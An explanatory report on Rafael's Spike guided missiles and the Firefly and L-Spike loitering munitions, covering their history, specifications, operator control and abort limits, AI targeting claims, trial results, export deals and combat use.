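# Rafael's Spike missiles and the Spike Firefly loitering munition

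## What are the Spike missiles and the Firefly?

Spike is a family of guided missiles from the Israeli company Rafael Advanced Defense Systems. It began as an anti-tank weapon and now ranges from a 10 kg shoulder-fired round to a 70 kg missile that can reach 50 km from a helicopter. By November 2026, 48 countries used Spike missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rafael Spike missile users convene in Cyprus for annual meeting*. Since 2018 the family has also included the Spike Firefly, a small hovering aircraft with an explosive charge, which an infantry soldier carries in a backpack.

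Rafael grew out of a weapons laboratory that the Israeli government founded in 1948, and the state still owns it, according to *Rafael Advanced Defense Systems*, a profile by the US arms-control group NTI. Its 2025 sales were about 21.7 billion shekels, a little over half of them to the Israeli army, according to Ynet's *Rafael posts another year of record sales at 21.7 billion shekels*.

### Seekers, data links and loitering

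An anti-tank guided missile is a rocket that carries an armour-piercing charge and corrects its course on the way to the target. With older types, such as the Franco-German MILAN, the gunner has to keep a sight on the tank until the missile hits, while the launcher steers the missile along that line. A Spike instead has a seeker in its nose, which is a camera or heat sensor together with the electronics that steer by its picture. The gunner marks an object in the picture, software called the target tracker follows it from frame to frame, and the missile keeps turning towards it. In FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*, Gal Papier, a marketing director at Rafael, calls Spike the first anti-tank missile with this kind of camera guidance. Most current Spikes pair a daylight camera with a thermal one, so they also work at night.

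After launch, a data link carries the missile's picture to the operator and the operator's commands to the missile. The link is either an optical fibre that unwinds behind the missile or a radio connection. Parsch (2024) explains in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* that the basic Spike locks on before launch and that the fibre came in with the longer-ranged versions. With a link, the operator can change the target or call off the attack in flight.

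A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. In practice, it differs from a missile in how long it can stay in the air. EuroSpike is the joint venture through which Rafael and two German firms sell the missiles in Europe. Its *Spike LR2* gives a speed of 130 to 180 metres per second for one of the infantry versions. At that speed, the missile covers its full ground range of 5.5 km in well under a minute, while the Firefly can stay up for fifteen minutes.

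### From a secret artillery weapon to an infantry missile

The oldest member of the family is also the heaviest. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with large tank forces, which the Israeli army had trouble stopping. Papier traces Spike to an urgent government request that year. Zvi Marmor, the head of Rafael's precision-weapons division, dates the start to 1974 in The Jerusalem Post's *Tammuz the 30 year story of Israel's famous missile*. He said the army needed to hit the convoys before they reached the border, and "we wanted a doomsday weapon". Defense Update's *Tamuz EO Guided Missile* dates the development work to the late 1970s. These dates are compatible if the engineering began some years after the request.

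The product was the Tamuz (also spelled Tammuz), a missile that its crew could steer by camera onto a target out of sight of the launcher. It entered Israeli service in 1981, according to both DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, and StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2021). The Israeli defence ministry dated this only to the 1980s, in an announcement carried by DefenceTalk's *Israel Introduces the Secret ‘Tamuz’ Missile* (2011). A special artillery unit, Meitar, operated the missile. One of the launch vehicles, the Pereh, had a dummy gun on the front to make it look like an ordinary tank.

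The Israeli army kept its use of the Tamuz secret until 1 August 2011. Rafael had been offering an export version since November 2009 under the name Spike NLOS, for "non line of sight", although accounts usually say the Tamuz stayed secret until 2011. *‘Super’ Spike missile triples range* (Donald, 2010) described the export version on display at a trade show a few months after Rafael began offering it. The army disclosed the weapon partly because it planned to bring in newer weapons and to buy no more of the Tamuz once its stock ran out, according to army sources cited in Katz's *IDF unveils special guided missile used in Lebanon, Gaza*.

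The original Tamuz almost certainly did not derive from the long-range infantry Spike, although Katz also wrote that it did and other news reports at the time repeated this. The infantry versions arrived only in 1997, sixteen years after the Tamuz entered service. Ran Gozali, then head of Rafael's land and naval division, called the Tamuz the first of the family in Israel Hayom's *Israel's Rafael unveils next generation anti-tank missile* (2022). Later models of the Tamuz may well have used parts from the infantry missiles, which would explain the confusion.

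The 1997 generation put the camera-in-the-nose idea into a weapon that a few soldiers could carry. Rafael named the versions by range. The medium-range MR could reach 2.5 km, the long-range LR 4 km and the heavier extended-range ER 8 km. The MR and LR weighed about 14 kg each and shared a tripod launcher. The "2" in today's LR2 and ER2 marks a redesign with more range at roughly the same weight.

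Rafael added the shoulder-fired SR at the light end of the family. It has no data link, and the operator cannot control it after launch, according to EuroSpike's *Spike SR*. In 2022, a sixth generation of the heavy NLOS raised the missile's range from 25 to 32 km when launched from the ground and from 32 to 50 km when launched from a helicopter.

The table below compares the main versions. The figures for the heavier missiles come from EuroSpike's *Spike ER2* and *Spike NLOS*. The figures for the Firefly as Rafael first showed it come from Valpolini's *Rafael*, a June 2018 article in the defence magazine EDR. The figures for the renamed version come from a company factsheet, as reported by Wasserbly (2025) in *AUSA 2025* for the defence publisher Janes. The weight of the L-Spike 4X comes from Molinelli (2025), in *Rafael unveils the L-SPIKE 4X at AUSA*, and its range comes from Rafael's announcement.

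| Version | Weight | Maximum range | Data link | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike SR | 10.3 kg with launcher | 2 km | None | 2012 (first shown) |
| Spike LR2 | About 13.4 kg | 5.5 km from the ground, 10 km from a helicopter | Optical fibre | 2018 (in service) |
| Spike ER2 | 35 kg | 10 km from the ground, 16 km from the air | Optical fibre or radio | 2018 (announced) |
| Spike NLOS | About 70 kg | 32 km from the ground, 50 km from a helicopter | Radio | 1981 (in Israeli service, as the Tamuz) |
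| Spike Firefly | 3 kg | 1.5 km in the open, 500 m in towns | Wireless, two-way | 2018 (first shown) |
| L-Spike 1x | 2.2 kg | 5 km | Wireless, two-way | 2025 (renamed and upgraded Firefly) |
| L-Spike 4X | 50 kg with canister | 40 km | Wireless | 2025 (first shown) |

The weights are not strictly comparable because some include a launcher or canister and others do not. For the NLOS, Donald gave about 156 pounds (71 kg) for the missile and canister, which suggests that EuroSpike's 70 kg may also include the canister. Air-launched ranges are longer partly because a missile that starts high and already moving can fly further before it runs out of energy, so the radio does not account for all of the ER2's extra 6 km. Most of the missiles carry shaped charges against armour, usually two in a row to defeat add-on explosive plates, and several can carry a blast or fragmentation warhead instead.

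### The Firefly

The Firefly has a square-section body 40 cm tall and 8 cm across, with a pair of two-blade rotors that fold for storage. The rotors are coaxial, with one above the other on the same axis, and turn in opposite directions. Each cancels the other's twist on the body, so the aircraft needs no tail rotor and can be very slim. A soldier pulls it out of its container and stands it on three retractable legs, according to Janes, and it takes off straight up. It manoeuvres at up to 60 km/h and dives at 70 km/h.

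The Firefly has a thermal camera, a colour day camera and proximity sensors at the bottom. The fragmentation warhead weighed 350 g in the 2018 version. With the warhead on board, the battery lasts 15 minutes. The soldier can replace the warhead with a second battery, which doubles the flight time to 30 minutes and turns the weapon into a small reconnaissance drone. The operator can also call back a Firefly carrying a warhead and use it again, provided that the warhead has not yet armed. The kit consists of three munitions, a rugged tablet and a backpack. In 2018 it weighed just under 15 kg, which one person can carry.

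Rafael designed the Firefly for urban combat, where the enemy is usually behind cover, such as a wall or a window frame, and soldiers can neither see nor hit him. Normally, one group keeps firing while another moves around the enemy's position. The Firefly flies over the cover instead. In 2018, The Jerusalem Post's *FireFly* quoted a company statement promising that the weapon would "essentially eliminate the value of cover" and make the old tactic obsolete. Rafael was promoting a weapon that, by Valpolini's account, was still in the last phase of development.

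Rafael had wanted a weapon like this for some time. In 2009 the Israeli army showed Rafael's Mini Spike, a 4 kg guided anti-personnel missile intended partly for hitting enemies behind obstacles. Rafael had dropped the missile by 2016.

Rafael calls the Firefly a Spike because its internal components come from the Spike missiles. The launch text in iHLS's *Rafael Unveils its New Tactical Loitering Weapon System for Urban Warfare* lists the shared components as the dual seeker, target tracker, homing algorithms, computer vision, safety and arming mechanism, and operator's interface. The Firefly has no rocket motor, and its warhead is far too small for a tank. Roukoz (2026), in *Singapore Airshow 2026*, lists people, weapon teams and light vehicles among its intended targets. By Rafael's reasoning, a Spike is defined by how it finds its target, and its airframe can take almost any form. Another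 reason for the name is presumably commercial, since dozens of armies already know it. In 2026 Rafael presented its loitering munitions to the annual club of Spike users, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

In October 2025, at the US Army association's annual show in Washington, Rafael announced that the Firefly was now the L-Spike 1x. Yaron Lavy, a marketing head at the company, told Wasserbly that the changes drew on two years of operations and included new software, in part for better daytime vision. On paper the weapon became lighter and gained range:

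| | Firefly, 2018 | L-Spike 1x, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one munition | 3 kg | 2.2 kg |
| Range | 1.5 km in the open, 500 m in towns | Up to 5 km |
| Warhead | 350 g | About 420 g |
| Flight time, armed / reconnaissance | 15 / 30 minutes | 15 / 30 minutes |
| Control unit | 1 kg | 2 kg |

The weight saving may be smaller than it looks, since Janes gave the earlier weight only as "less than 3 kg". At 60 km/h, a fifteen-minute battery allows about 15 km of flight in still air, so the battery cannot have limited the 2018 version to 1.5 km, or to 500 m among buildings. The data link almost certainly set that limit, and the longer range probably comes from a better link, which would fit with the heavier control unit. Rafael's release of November 2025, which ASDNews' *Rafael Introduces L-SPIKE 1x* (2025) reproduced, gives no separate range for towns, so the "up to 5 km" should be compared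 with the old 1.5 km and not with the 500 m. A flight out to 5 km takes about five minutes, which leaves an armed munition roughly ten minutes to wait there.

The same release shows a change in the weapon's intended user. In 2018 Rafael talked about the individual soldier in a street fight. By 2025 it was pitching the L-Spike 1x to the commander of a company, a unit of very roughly a hundred soldiers, as a private air force that would let him fight without calling for outside air or artillery support.

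### The L-Spike 4X

At the same Washington show, Rafael introduced a second loitering weapon, the L-Spike 4X, which is easily confused with the 1x because their names are nearly identical. The 4X is a winged, jet-powered missile that weighs more than twenty times as much as the 1x. It has a range of 40 km, which it can cover in five minutes, and it can loiter for up to 25 minutes, according to the company announcement in EDR Magazine's *Rafael to Unveil L-SPIKE 4X launched effect at AUSA 2025* (2025). Its average speed over that distance is therefore 480 km/h, about the speed of the infantry missiles and eight times that of the Firefly. It comes with either an anti-tank or a multi-purpose warhead.

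Breaking Defense's *Rafael unveils new high-speed L-Spike 4X loitering munition* (2025) described the L-Spike 4X as rocket-powered. Rafael says it is jet-powered, and Molinelli noted an air intake under the body, which a rocket would not need. A Rafael programme officer explained in Army Technology's *AUSA 2025* (2025) that the name is meant to signal the munition's 40 km range. The 1x does not fit this pattern, since its range is 5 km rather than 10 km.

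The 4X is in effect a Spike NLOS that can loiter. It fits the launchers that NLOS customers already own, on vehicles, ships or helicopters. Rafael calls it a "launched effect", the US Army's term for unmanned systems that a vehicle, ship or aircraft releases to scout or strike, which shows that the company has the US Army in mind as a buyer. When Army Technology asked what one costs, Rafael could not give an estimate.

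## Who chooses and follows the target, the operator or the weapon?

In every mode that Rafael and its sales partners have described, a person chooses the target. In most of them, the weapon then follows it by itself. The modes differ mainly in how late the person can change that choice. Since 2022 Rafael has advertised software that helps find the target, which could shift more of the work to the weapon.

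Writers use the word "autonomous" for different jobs, which causes much of the confusion about these weapons. Navigating means flying to a place. Tracking means keeping hold of an object after somebody has marked it. Recognising means finding or classifying possible targets in a picture that nobody has marked, and selecting means deciding which of them to attack. EuroSpike's *Our systems* uses "autonomous" for tracking when it describes a missile that "autonomously tracks the target after launch". Valpolini uses it for navigating when he describes the Firefly's autonomous mode, in which it flies by waypoints (positions set in advance). Software can do either job without being able to recognise targets.

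### One engagement in each mode

| Mode | Who finds the target | Who designates it | What follows it | When a person can last stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget | The operator | The operator, before launch | The target tracker | Before launch |
| Fire, observe and update | The operator | The operator, before launch or in flight | The target tracker, with corrections by the operator | In flight, over the data link |
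| Fire to coordinates | Often another unit, then the operator in the seeker's picture | The operator, in flight | The target tracker or the operator, once the missile is near | In flight, over the data link |
| Firefly | The operator, on the video | The operator, on the tablet | The target tracker | At least until the attack command |

The shoulder-fired Spike SR has only a fire-and-forget mode. The gunner switches on the seeker, locks the tracker onto the target, fires and throws the launcher away, according to Army Technology. The weapon is ready within six seconds of power-up. After launch, nobody can stop the missile, even if a bus pulls up beside the target or the tracker switches to the wrong vehicle.

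In the LR2's fire, observe and update mode, the gunner sees the picture sent back along the fibre and can correct the aim, pick another target or abort. Once he has designated a target, the tracker holds the aimpoint and leaves him free for other tasks, according to AIN's *Network-Enabled Spike Unveiled* (2017). A gunner who trusts the tracker and looks away is in effect using a fire-and-forget missile, although he can still intervene. The phrase "operator-in-the-loop" covers both him and a gunner who watches to the end. At the other extreme, EuroSpike describes a "Fire and Steer" mode for the ER2, in which the operator launches without a lock and steers the missile by hand.

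To fire at map coordinates, the operator relies on a position reported by a drone crew or another unit. The missile flies towards it using an inertial measurement unit, a set of sensors that register the missile's own motion. Defense Update calls this a "blind launch" because the launching vehicle does not need to see the target. As the missile gets close, the operator searches the seeker's picture for the target and locks on, a mode known as lock-on after launch. According to Army Technology, the Spike NLOS is used mainly for such indirect attacks.

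The US Army's account in *Army Fires Spike NLOS in Poland* (Bazinet, 2025) is a little misleading because it says the missile locks on before launch, which is only one option. *Rafael unveils sixth-generation Spike NLOS* (Hughes) distinguishes a direct attack from a flight to coordinates the crew has received. In the second case, there may be nothing in the picture to lock onto at launch.

The coordinates mode also divides the choice between whoever sent the position, who chose the place, and the operator, who chooses the object there. The sixth-generation NLOS can add another person. Valpolini (2022), in *Rafael Unveils the Spike NLOS 6th Generation Missile*, reproduced a company release describing a helicopter that fires the missile and leaves, after which a ground vehicle takes control of the missile in flight. People still make every decision in that chain, but the person who makes the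 last decision may know little about why somebody ordered the strike.

A Firefly flight is slower and involves more searching. The soldier either sets waypoints or steers the munition by touching the video on the tablet. When he finds a target, he locks onto it and orders the attack, and the munition homes in, according to Army Recognition's *Rafael displays SPIKE Firefly loitering munition* (2022). The War Zone's *Israel's FireFly Urban Warfare Drone Spotted In Jenin* (2023) describes the waypoint mode as an autopilot. This is a better description than Valpolini's, which contrasts the mode with "keeping the man in the loop" and so suggests that nobody is in charge of the weapon. In these accounts, nobody steers the munition while it follows waypoints, but the soldier must still order the attack.

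### How late can the operator change his mind?

Published accounts differ on how late a soldier can call back a Firefly. Valpolini writes that the soldier can do so only if the warhead has not armed, and a company account in Defense Advancement's *US Army Trials SPIKE FIREFLY Loitering Munition* (2022) gives the same condition. Army Recognition puts the limit at the final attack command. According to The War Zone, the operator can abort a strike if noncombatants come into view, which suggests an even later limit.

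Most of the disagreement goes away if recall is distinguished from abort. In its order announcement, Rafael (2020) says that the soldier can abort or wave off an attack, and also promises "full, safe returnability" until the attack command. Returnability means that the munition can come back and fly again, and it ends when the soldier orders the attack. Arming probably happens at or very near that moment, since no soldier wants an armed warhead flying back to him, so the two stated limits are likely the same. An abort only has to spare the target, and Army Technology describes it as cancelling the mission in mid-flight and ditching the weapon harmlessly.

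Rafael's announcement gives no time limit for aborting an attack. The abort is also called a wave-off, which in naval aviation is an order to break off a landing at the last moment. Janes' *IDF acquires Spike Firefly loitering munition* lists a "man-in-the-loop override" of the guidance. Both terms suggest that the soldier can still turn the Firefly away during its dive, but Rafael has not said so outright.

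Even if the soldier can intervene during the dive, he has little time. The Firefly dives at 70 km/h, so a dive from 100 m away lasts 5.1 seconds. The 2025 factsheet that Wasserbly saw gives the same dive speed for the upgraded version, the L-Spike 1x. In those five seconds the soldier has to notice the problem, decide what to do and touch the screen, and the munition has to turn. If someone steps out of a doorway when the Firefly is 20 m away, about one second is left.

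The missiles leave much less time to abort. At the speed EuroSpike gives for the LR2, a flight to full ground range takes 31 to 42 seconds, and the last 100 m take 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. A gunner who spots a mistake early can abort, but can do almost nothing about a person who appears at the end. The Firefly's main advantage is the time before the attack command, when a soldier can watch a window for several minutes and then bring the munition back.

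The British army received its first Spike NLOS missiles in 2007, under the name Exactor, and found them too fast and too difficult to control. The crews also had a low-resolution display. Britain then paid for a new version, the Mk 5, with wings that made it slower and more manoeuvrable, giving up speed so that operators could control the missile properly. No hit rates are public for either version, so it is unclear how often the early missiles missed.

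### What the AI claims would change

Rafael says four products in the family use artificial intelligence. Its wording matters because tracking a target and recognizing one have very different consequences for the operator.

| Date | Weapon | Rafael's wording | What it would change for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Spike LR2 | "smart target tracker with AI features" | Fewer corrections when something briefly hides the target |
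| June 2022 | Spike NLOS, sixth generation | "target images can be matched with the missile's video images during flight" | Checking a match instead of searching for the target |
| October 2025 | L-Spike 4X | "automatic target recognition and target image acquisition" | Reviewing possible targets that software has found |
| November 2025 | L-Spike 1x | "AI-based prediction of target movement" | Less work in following a moving target |

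The first claim dates from 29 May 2017, according to *Israeli defense company unveils 5th-generation Spike missile* (Ahronheim, 2017), and the wording above comes from DefenceTalk. According to Defense Update, ordinary trackers tend to fail when a target goes behind an obstacle or blends into its background. Older fire-and-forget missiles would then fail too, and the next generation would need help from the operator. The LR2 is supposed to keep tracking the target without the operator's help.

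All of that is tracking, but a day after the announcement, IsraelDefense's *Rafael Unveils Fifth-Generation Spike Variant* (2017) listed "advanced target recognition and tracking" among the missile's features. Rafael seems to have treated recognition as the bigger step. FlightGlobal reported that Gideon Weiss, a vice-president at the company, called its Spice 250, an air-launched munition with automatic target recognition, "the first AI weapon". This was a sales claim, but it suggests that he did not count the LR2's tracker as AI.

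The distinction between choosing a target and following it is less clear when the target disappears and comes back. If a truck drives behind a building and a truck comes out on the other side, the software has to determine whether it is the same truck, and in fire-and-forget mode nobody can correct a mistake. A better tracker should make fewer such mistakes, but it may also make the gunner less likely to be watching when one happens.

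Target Image Acquisition, the 2022 feature, is a narrow form of recognition in which the software compares a picture of the target with the video from the seeker. Another unit can send the picture, whereas before it passed the target to the missile as coordinates. Rafael says that in a group of enemy tanks, the missile can "identify the commander's tank, or the most important hostile asset". The process described in the release does not require the software to rank the tanks, because whoever supplies the picture has already chosen one. The release also says that the match designates the target to an operator. The operator then has to check the match, and the danger is that he approves a wrong one because the software has already marked it.

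Automatic target recognition on the 4X would go further, since the term usually means recognition that doesn't need a picture of one particular vehicle. Rafael's announcement of the missile, reproduced by ASDNews, says that a single operator can supervise up to four missiles "while retaining human decision authority". Calibre Defence's *Loitering with the L-Spike 4X from Rafael* says that the AI functions help with detection and recognition, while the autonomy lets one person keep control of four missiles. Rafael had already promised the same number for the sixth-generation NLOS.

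How much authority the operator keeps depends on the pace of the attack. If all four missiles began their final run 2 km out, at the 4X's average transit speed of about 133 metres per second, he would have 15 seconds to handle them all, or less than four seconds per missile. He can avoid this by letting them loiter and attacking one target at a time. But Rafael also promotes the 4X's speed, and an operator in a hurry will rely on whatever the software has highlighted.

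Headlines have also gone beyond Rafael's claim. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its machine-written entry on the L-Spike family is titled *Rafael Unveils AI-Enabled Loitering Missiles with Autonomous Targeting* (2025), but the entry's summary mentions only autonomous recognition and navigation.

Rafael claims in a release in ASDNews that the L-Spike 1x can track targets and predict where they will move. Roukoz credits the weapon with further abilities, such as building a map from its own sensors so that it can fly without GPS, and picking up a target again after it has passed behind cover. He also writes that the algorithms allow "automatic detection of suspicious behaviour". This is his most consequential claim because, if it is accurate, software would draw a soldier's attention to people based on how they act. Rafael's release mentions no such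 function, and Roukoz does not explain which behaviour counts as suspicious. It is safer to treat the phrase as a reporter's interpretation until Rafael itself describes such a function. Even in Roukoz's account, a human authorises the final strike when the munition pursues a target semi-autonomously.

None of the four announcements came with test data.

### What the trials measured

The worst published result comes from Canada, which bought the LR2 in a hurry for its troops in Latvia. On 15 and 16 July 2024, during training that the company ran, five of eight missiles had what the defence department called "functionality issues", according to Pugliese's *What is Happening With Canada's Spike Missile Procurement?*. The problems also affected launchers, but nobody was hurt. The department had skipped live firings when it chose the weapon, and it accepted the risk because all the potential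 bidders had already delivered thousands of units to other customers.

The department said it was still looking for the root cause, and it has not published one since. Canada kept the contract. National Defence's *Canada-led NATO Multinational Brigade* (June 2026) lists the "procurement and delivery" of LR2 missiles among the country's investments, so at least some have probably arrived. The release does not mention a repair or new firings.

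Five failures in eight shots is alarming, but the sample is small. If the eight missiles were typical of all LR2s, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 24% to 91%. They may well not have been typical, since one bad batch or a faulty launcher could have caused several of the failures.

In 2019, India's army fired two Spike LR missiles at the Infantry School in Mhow, in front of the army chief, and both hit, according to Army Recognition, citing an Indian newspaper. The soldiers deliberately fired into the sun with the daylight camera and used the thermal camera on an unheated target. Because these conditions made the picture worse, the firings come closer to a test of the tracker than any others published. Still, two hits out of two are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 16%.

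Most of the American results come from sellers. In August 2025, an NLOS team at a proving ground in Utah scored direct hits with all three missiles it fired, two of them on obstructed targets, according to Lockheed Martin's *Spike NLOS Down Selected For M-LRPSM Competition* (2025). Lockheed Martin, Rafael's American partner, was competing for a contract at the time. That month, US and Polish crews also struck targets at sea from up to 25 km away. Bazinet's article on those firings does not give the number of missiles.

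The Firefly's main public trial was a US Army experiment at Fort Benning in 2022. Over two days, seven infantry squads learned to use the weapon with inert rounds and a simulator in the control unit, then used it in mock battles in an urban area. In one scenario, the operators flew an inert Firefly into a sniper's position on an upper floor. Defense Advancement's account, which follows the company's, reports positive feedback from the soldiers and quotes a British officer who thought such weapons could let platoons do things they now depend on higher units for. It doesn't give the number of attempts, hits or misses. The experiment tested whether infantry could learn the weapon quickly and find a use for it, and the result is encouraging on that question.

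Israel ran its own Firefly trials in late 2019 and early 2020, according to Janes, but the results are not public. Rafael has since claimed a "flawless safety record" for the weapon in intensive operational use, without giving the number of flights or defining a safety incident. The claim presumably refers to accidents with the munition, which would not include cases where it worked correctly but hit the wrong person.

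These firing reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate for the tracker, even if all the shots are added up. A missile can malfunction because of a bad motor, a broken fibre or a dead battery, so Canada's five failures may have had nothing to do with tracking. Hits are just as hard to interpret, because in fire, observe and update mode the gunner can put a tracker that has lost the target back on it, and the shot is still recorded as a success. Most of the reports do not give the mode. The error that matters most to bystanders is the tracker jumping from the marked object to a similar one nearby, and this cannot show up on a range with only one target.

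A proper test would record every lock, every correction by the operator and every jump to another object, in scenes with several similar objects. It would also need many more attempts, because showing with 95% confidence that a tracker goes wrong less than once in a hundred engagements takes about 300 in a row without an error. Canada's minimum order was 160 missiles, according to National Defence's *Portable Anti-X Missile UOR*, so an army buying on that scale will not settle the question with live rounds. Rafael can run the software on recorded seeker video without firing anything and almost certainly has figures of this kind, but it has not published them.

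## Who has bought these weapons, and how have they been used?

Dozens of countries have bought Spikes, but Israel accounts for most of their known combat use. Israeli strikes in Gaza in 2008–09 and 2024 killed civilians with missiles that were probably Spikes. In both cases, the evidence suggests that people misjudged what they were looking at, and there is little sign that a missile lost its target.

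The Jerusalem Post reported that four countries became users of Spike in the year to November 2026, and that Rafael had made about 40,000 of the missiles by then. The production figure is probably out of date, since Rafael gave the same one in 2023. Rafael said then that about 7,000 had been used in trials, training and combat, so most of the Spikes made were still in storage.

### EuroSpike and local production

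The German arms makers Rheinmetall and Diehl each own 40% of EuroSpike, and Rafael owns the other 20%, according to Globes' *Spain to buy Rafael German unit missiles despite Israel protest*. News reports often wrongly call EuroSpike a Rafael subsidiary. A European defence ministry that orders from EuroSpike buys an Israeli design from a mostly German-owned company.

Lithuania has a framework contract that lets its ministry order Spike LR2 missiles in batches, and it had received €11.5 million worth by July 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Lithuania continues to build up stocks of Israeli anti-tank missiles* (2026). The missiles go on the Vilkas, a Lithuanian version of the German Boxer armoured vehicle, and Rafael also makes the turret. A country that has paid for such turrets has a strong reason to keep buying the missile that fits them. In November 2026 a Rafael subsidiary, presumably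 EuroSpike, won an €84.5 million contract to supply Finland with anti-tank missiles, according to Elmas's (2026) weekly roundup for Globes, an Israeli business daily.

Many buyers also want to build the missile in their own countries. A local factory brings jobs and skills, and makes the army less dependent on foreign deliveries during a war. According to Fiorenza (2023), Spain ordered 260 launchers and 2,600 missiles of the older LR type in 2007, and received the first Spanish-built ones in June 2009.

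Thailand's defence technology institute signed an agreement with Rafael in 2023 that started with technology transfers and a study of making components. Production of two Spike versions, the ER and the NLOS, could follow, but a Thai official told Janes that this also depended on purchase contracts from the Thai armed forces.

### The American market

The US Army announced in 2020 that it would buy the Spike NLOS for its Apache helicopters, and in 2022 it was paying about $250,000 per missile.

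The shoulder-fired Spike SR is at a much earlier stage, and the US Army has not yet decided whether to buy any. In September 2026 Rafael Systems Global Sustainment (2026), a Rafael subsidiary in Virginia, announced an agreement for the missile's "U.S. Qualification and Development". The agreement is an "other transaction", a type of contract that US agencies use for prototypes because it avoids many of the normal purchasing rules. The company will adapt the missile to American requirements, integrate it and test it. US soldiers had rated the weapon favourably in an exercise more than five years earlier, in January 2021, according to the Greek defence site OnAlert.

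### Spain cancels, then turns to Germany

In October 2023 the Spanish government approved the purchase of 168 LR2 launchers and 1,680 missiles for about €285 million, or roughly €170,000 per missile including launchers and support. Rafael's Spanish subsidiary, Pap Tecnos, was to build them in Spain.

On 3 June 2025 Spain's defence ministry said it was cancelling the deal because it wanted to move away from Israeli military technology (Blackburn, Euronews, 2025). A government spokesperson said the goal was "a total disconnection from Israeli technology", according to Spain in English's *Spain cancels €285m contract for anti-tank missiles built by Israeli subsidiary* (2025). JNS's *Madrid spikes purchase of Israeli anti-tank missile* reported that the ministry had so far only suspended the contract. The cancellation seems to have become formal by September, when Anadolu Ajansı's *Spain cancels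 $1.1B worth of Israeli arms deals* (2025) listed it alongside a €700 million contract for rocket launchers.

The army still needed missiles, and in February 2026 Globes reported that Spain had turned to EuroSpike for the MELLS, the European variant of the LR2. The government justified the choice by saying that the missile's components are made in Europe. The choice also allowed Spain to keep using the older Spikes it had operated for 17 years.

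The measure fails by the spokesperson's own standard, because Rafael designed the missile and owns a fifth of the company that sells it. It probably did cost Rafael money, since a fifth of EuroSpike's profit is worth less than a contract for Rafael's own subsidiary. Spain also lost a production line because of the measure, one that would have given Pap Tecnos several years of work and supported dozens of jobs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense companies assess return to Spain following election*.

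At the end of November 2026, the German-made missiles were still "expected". The conservative People's Party had just won the most seats in a general election, but not a majority, and Israeli industry officials hoped a new government would reopen talks.

Canada faced similar criticism and kept its $43 million LR2 contract. The defence department had planned to send 29 soldiers to Israel in July 2024 to learn to operate and maintain the missile, according to documents obtained by The Maple, a Canadian news site. The faults that appeared in the Canadian firings that month had been fixed by May 2025, according to an Ottawa Citizen report cited by The Maple.

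### Did Vietnam buy the Firefly?

In early 2026 several outlets reported that Vietnam had signed a contract worth about $250 million with Rafael, which included a factory in Vietnam and the transfer of know-how. Calcalist's *Vietnam to produce Rafael Spike missiles locally in $250 million deal* identified the weapon as the Firefly, citing the French newsletter Intelligence Online. Rafael declined to comment. According to Tran's *Vietnam's Israel defence ties complicate historic Palestinian solidarity*, Hanoi had not officially announced the deal, although state media had begun to praise the weapon.

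The deal itself is plausible. Tran explains that Israeli weapons appeal to Hanoi because they often come with technology and without the political conditions that Western suppliers usually attach. Vietnam had already bought Israeli air defences and satellites.

The identity of the weapon is much less certain. Calcalist gives it a range of up to 40 km, which matches the L-Spike 4X that Rafael had introduced three months earlier. Even the upgraded Firefly reaches only 5 km. Calcalist also describes the purchase as anti-tank missiles, which fits the 4X but not the Firefly. Somebody may have confused the two loitering weapons, or the contract may cover both. Until one of the parties names the weapon, Calcalist's report is weak evidence that the Firefly has found a foreign buyer. In *After use in combat, Rafael looks to future for Spike FireFly loitering*, Rafael's Zvi Marmor told Breaking Defense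 that the Firefly had no foreign buyer under contract in July 2023.

### How Iran came to copy the Spike

Iran reportedly obtained Spikes from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it backs, which had captured some from Israel during the 2006 war in Lebanon. In July 2021 Iran presented the Almas ("diamond"), a missile that closely resembles the Spike. A video that appeared on 25 January 2024 seemed to show Hezbollah firing an Almas at an Israeli surveillance post at Shlomi, near the border. Israeli troops captured Almas missiles in Lebanon later that year.

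Accounts of how Iran copied the Spike usually say that the missiles Hezbollah captured in 2006 were medium-range MRs. The MR has a range of only 2.5 km, but the first Almas, the Iranian copy, reportedly reaches 4 km, the same as the Spike LR. Either Hezbollah also captured some LRs or Iranian engineers improved on the MR. Later Almas models reportedly match the heavier Spike ER and perhaps the NLOS. Nobody has reported that Hezbollah captured either of those in 2006, so Iran must have developed part of the series itself or had other sources.

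About fifteen years passed between the missile's capture and the first public appearance of a copy. Export controls and cancelled contracts could not have prevented the copying, because the missile was lost on a battlefield. Hezbollah's operators are also not bound by any rules Israel sets for its own operators.

### Spikes in combat

Britain bought its Spike NLOS missiles to hit mortar crews in Iraq and later took them to Afghanistan. Azerbaijan used Spikes against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Most of what is known about their use in that war comes from Azerbaijan, which had reason to show hits and leave out misses.

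The most unusual use was inside Iran, during Israel's attack in June 2025. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, released film of agents setting up missile launchers there to destroy air defences. Iranian state media then showed captured Spike launchers and said their operators had controlled them remotely over the internet. Each side had its own reasons to publish, so their agreement that launchers were placed inside Iran makes this one of the better-attested cases. It is not known how many missiles hit their targets.

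Remote control of this kind moves the crew out of danger, but it doesn't by itself mean that software chooses the target. An operator abroad can mark an air-defence radar in the seeker's picture much as a gunner beside the launcher would. The remote operator depends more on the connection, though, and if it fails after launch, the missile has only its tracker to guide it.

Israel used Spikes again in 2026, in Lebanon and against Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post, most of the 23 countries represented at the annual meeting of Spike users in Cyprus that November attended to learn about this use. Each campaign therefore helps Rafael's sales. The relevant parts of the meeting were closed to outsiders, and neither Rafael nor the Israeli army has published how many missiles were fired or what share hit.

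### The Firefly in Jenin and Gaza

The Firefly's first reported combat use was in July 2023, during a large Israeli raid on the city and refugee camp of Jenin in the West Bank. Two commando units, Duvdevan and Maglan, used six Fireflies against targets that included command centres holding dozens of explosive charges, according to Ynet. The army called the result a remarkable success and was considering using the weapon for targeted killings.

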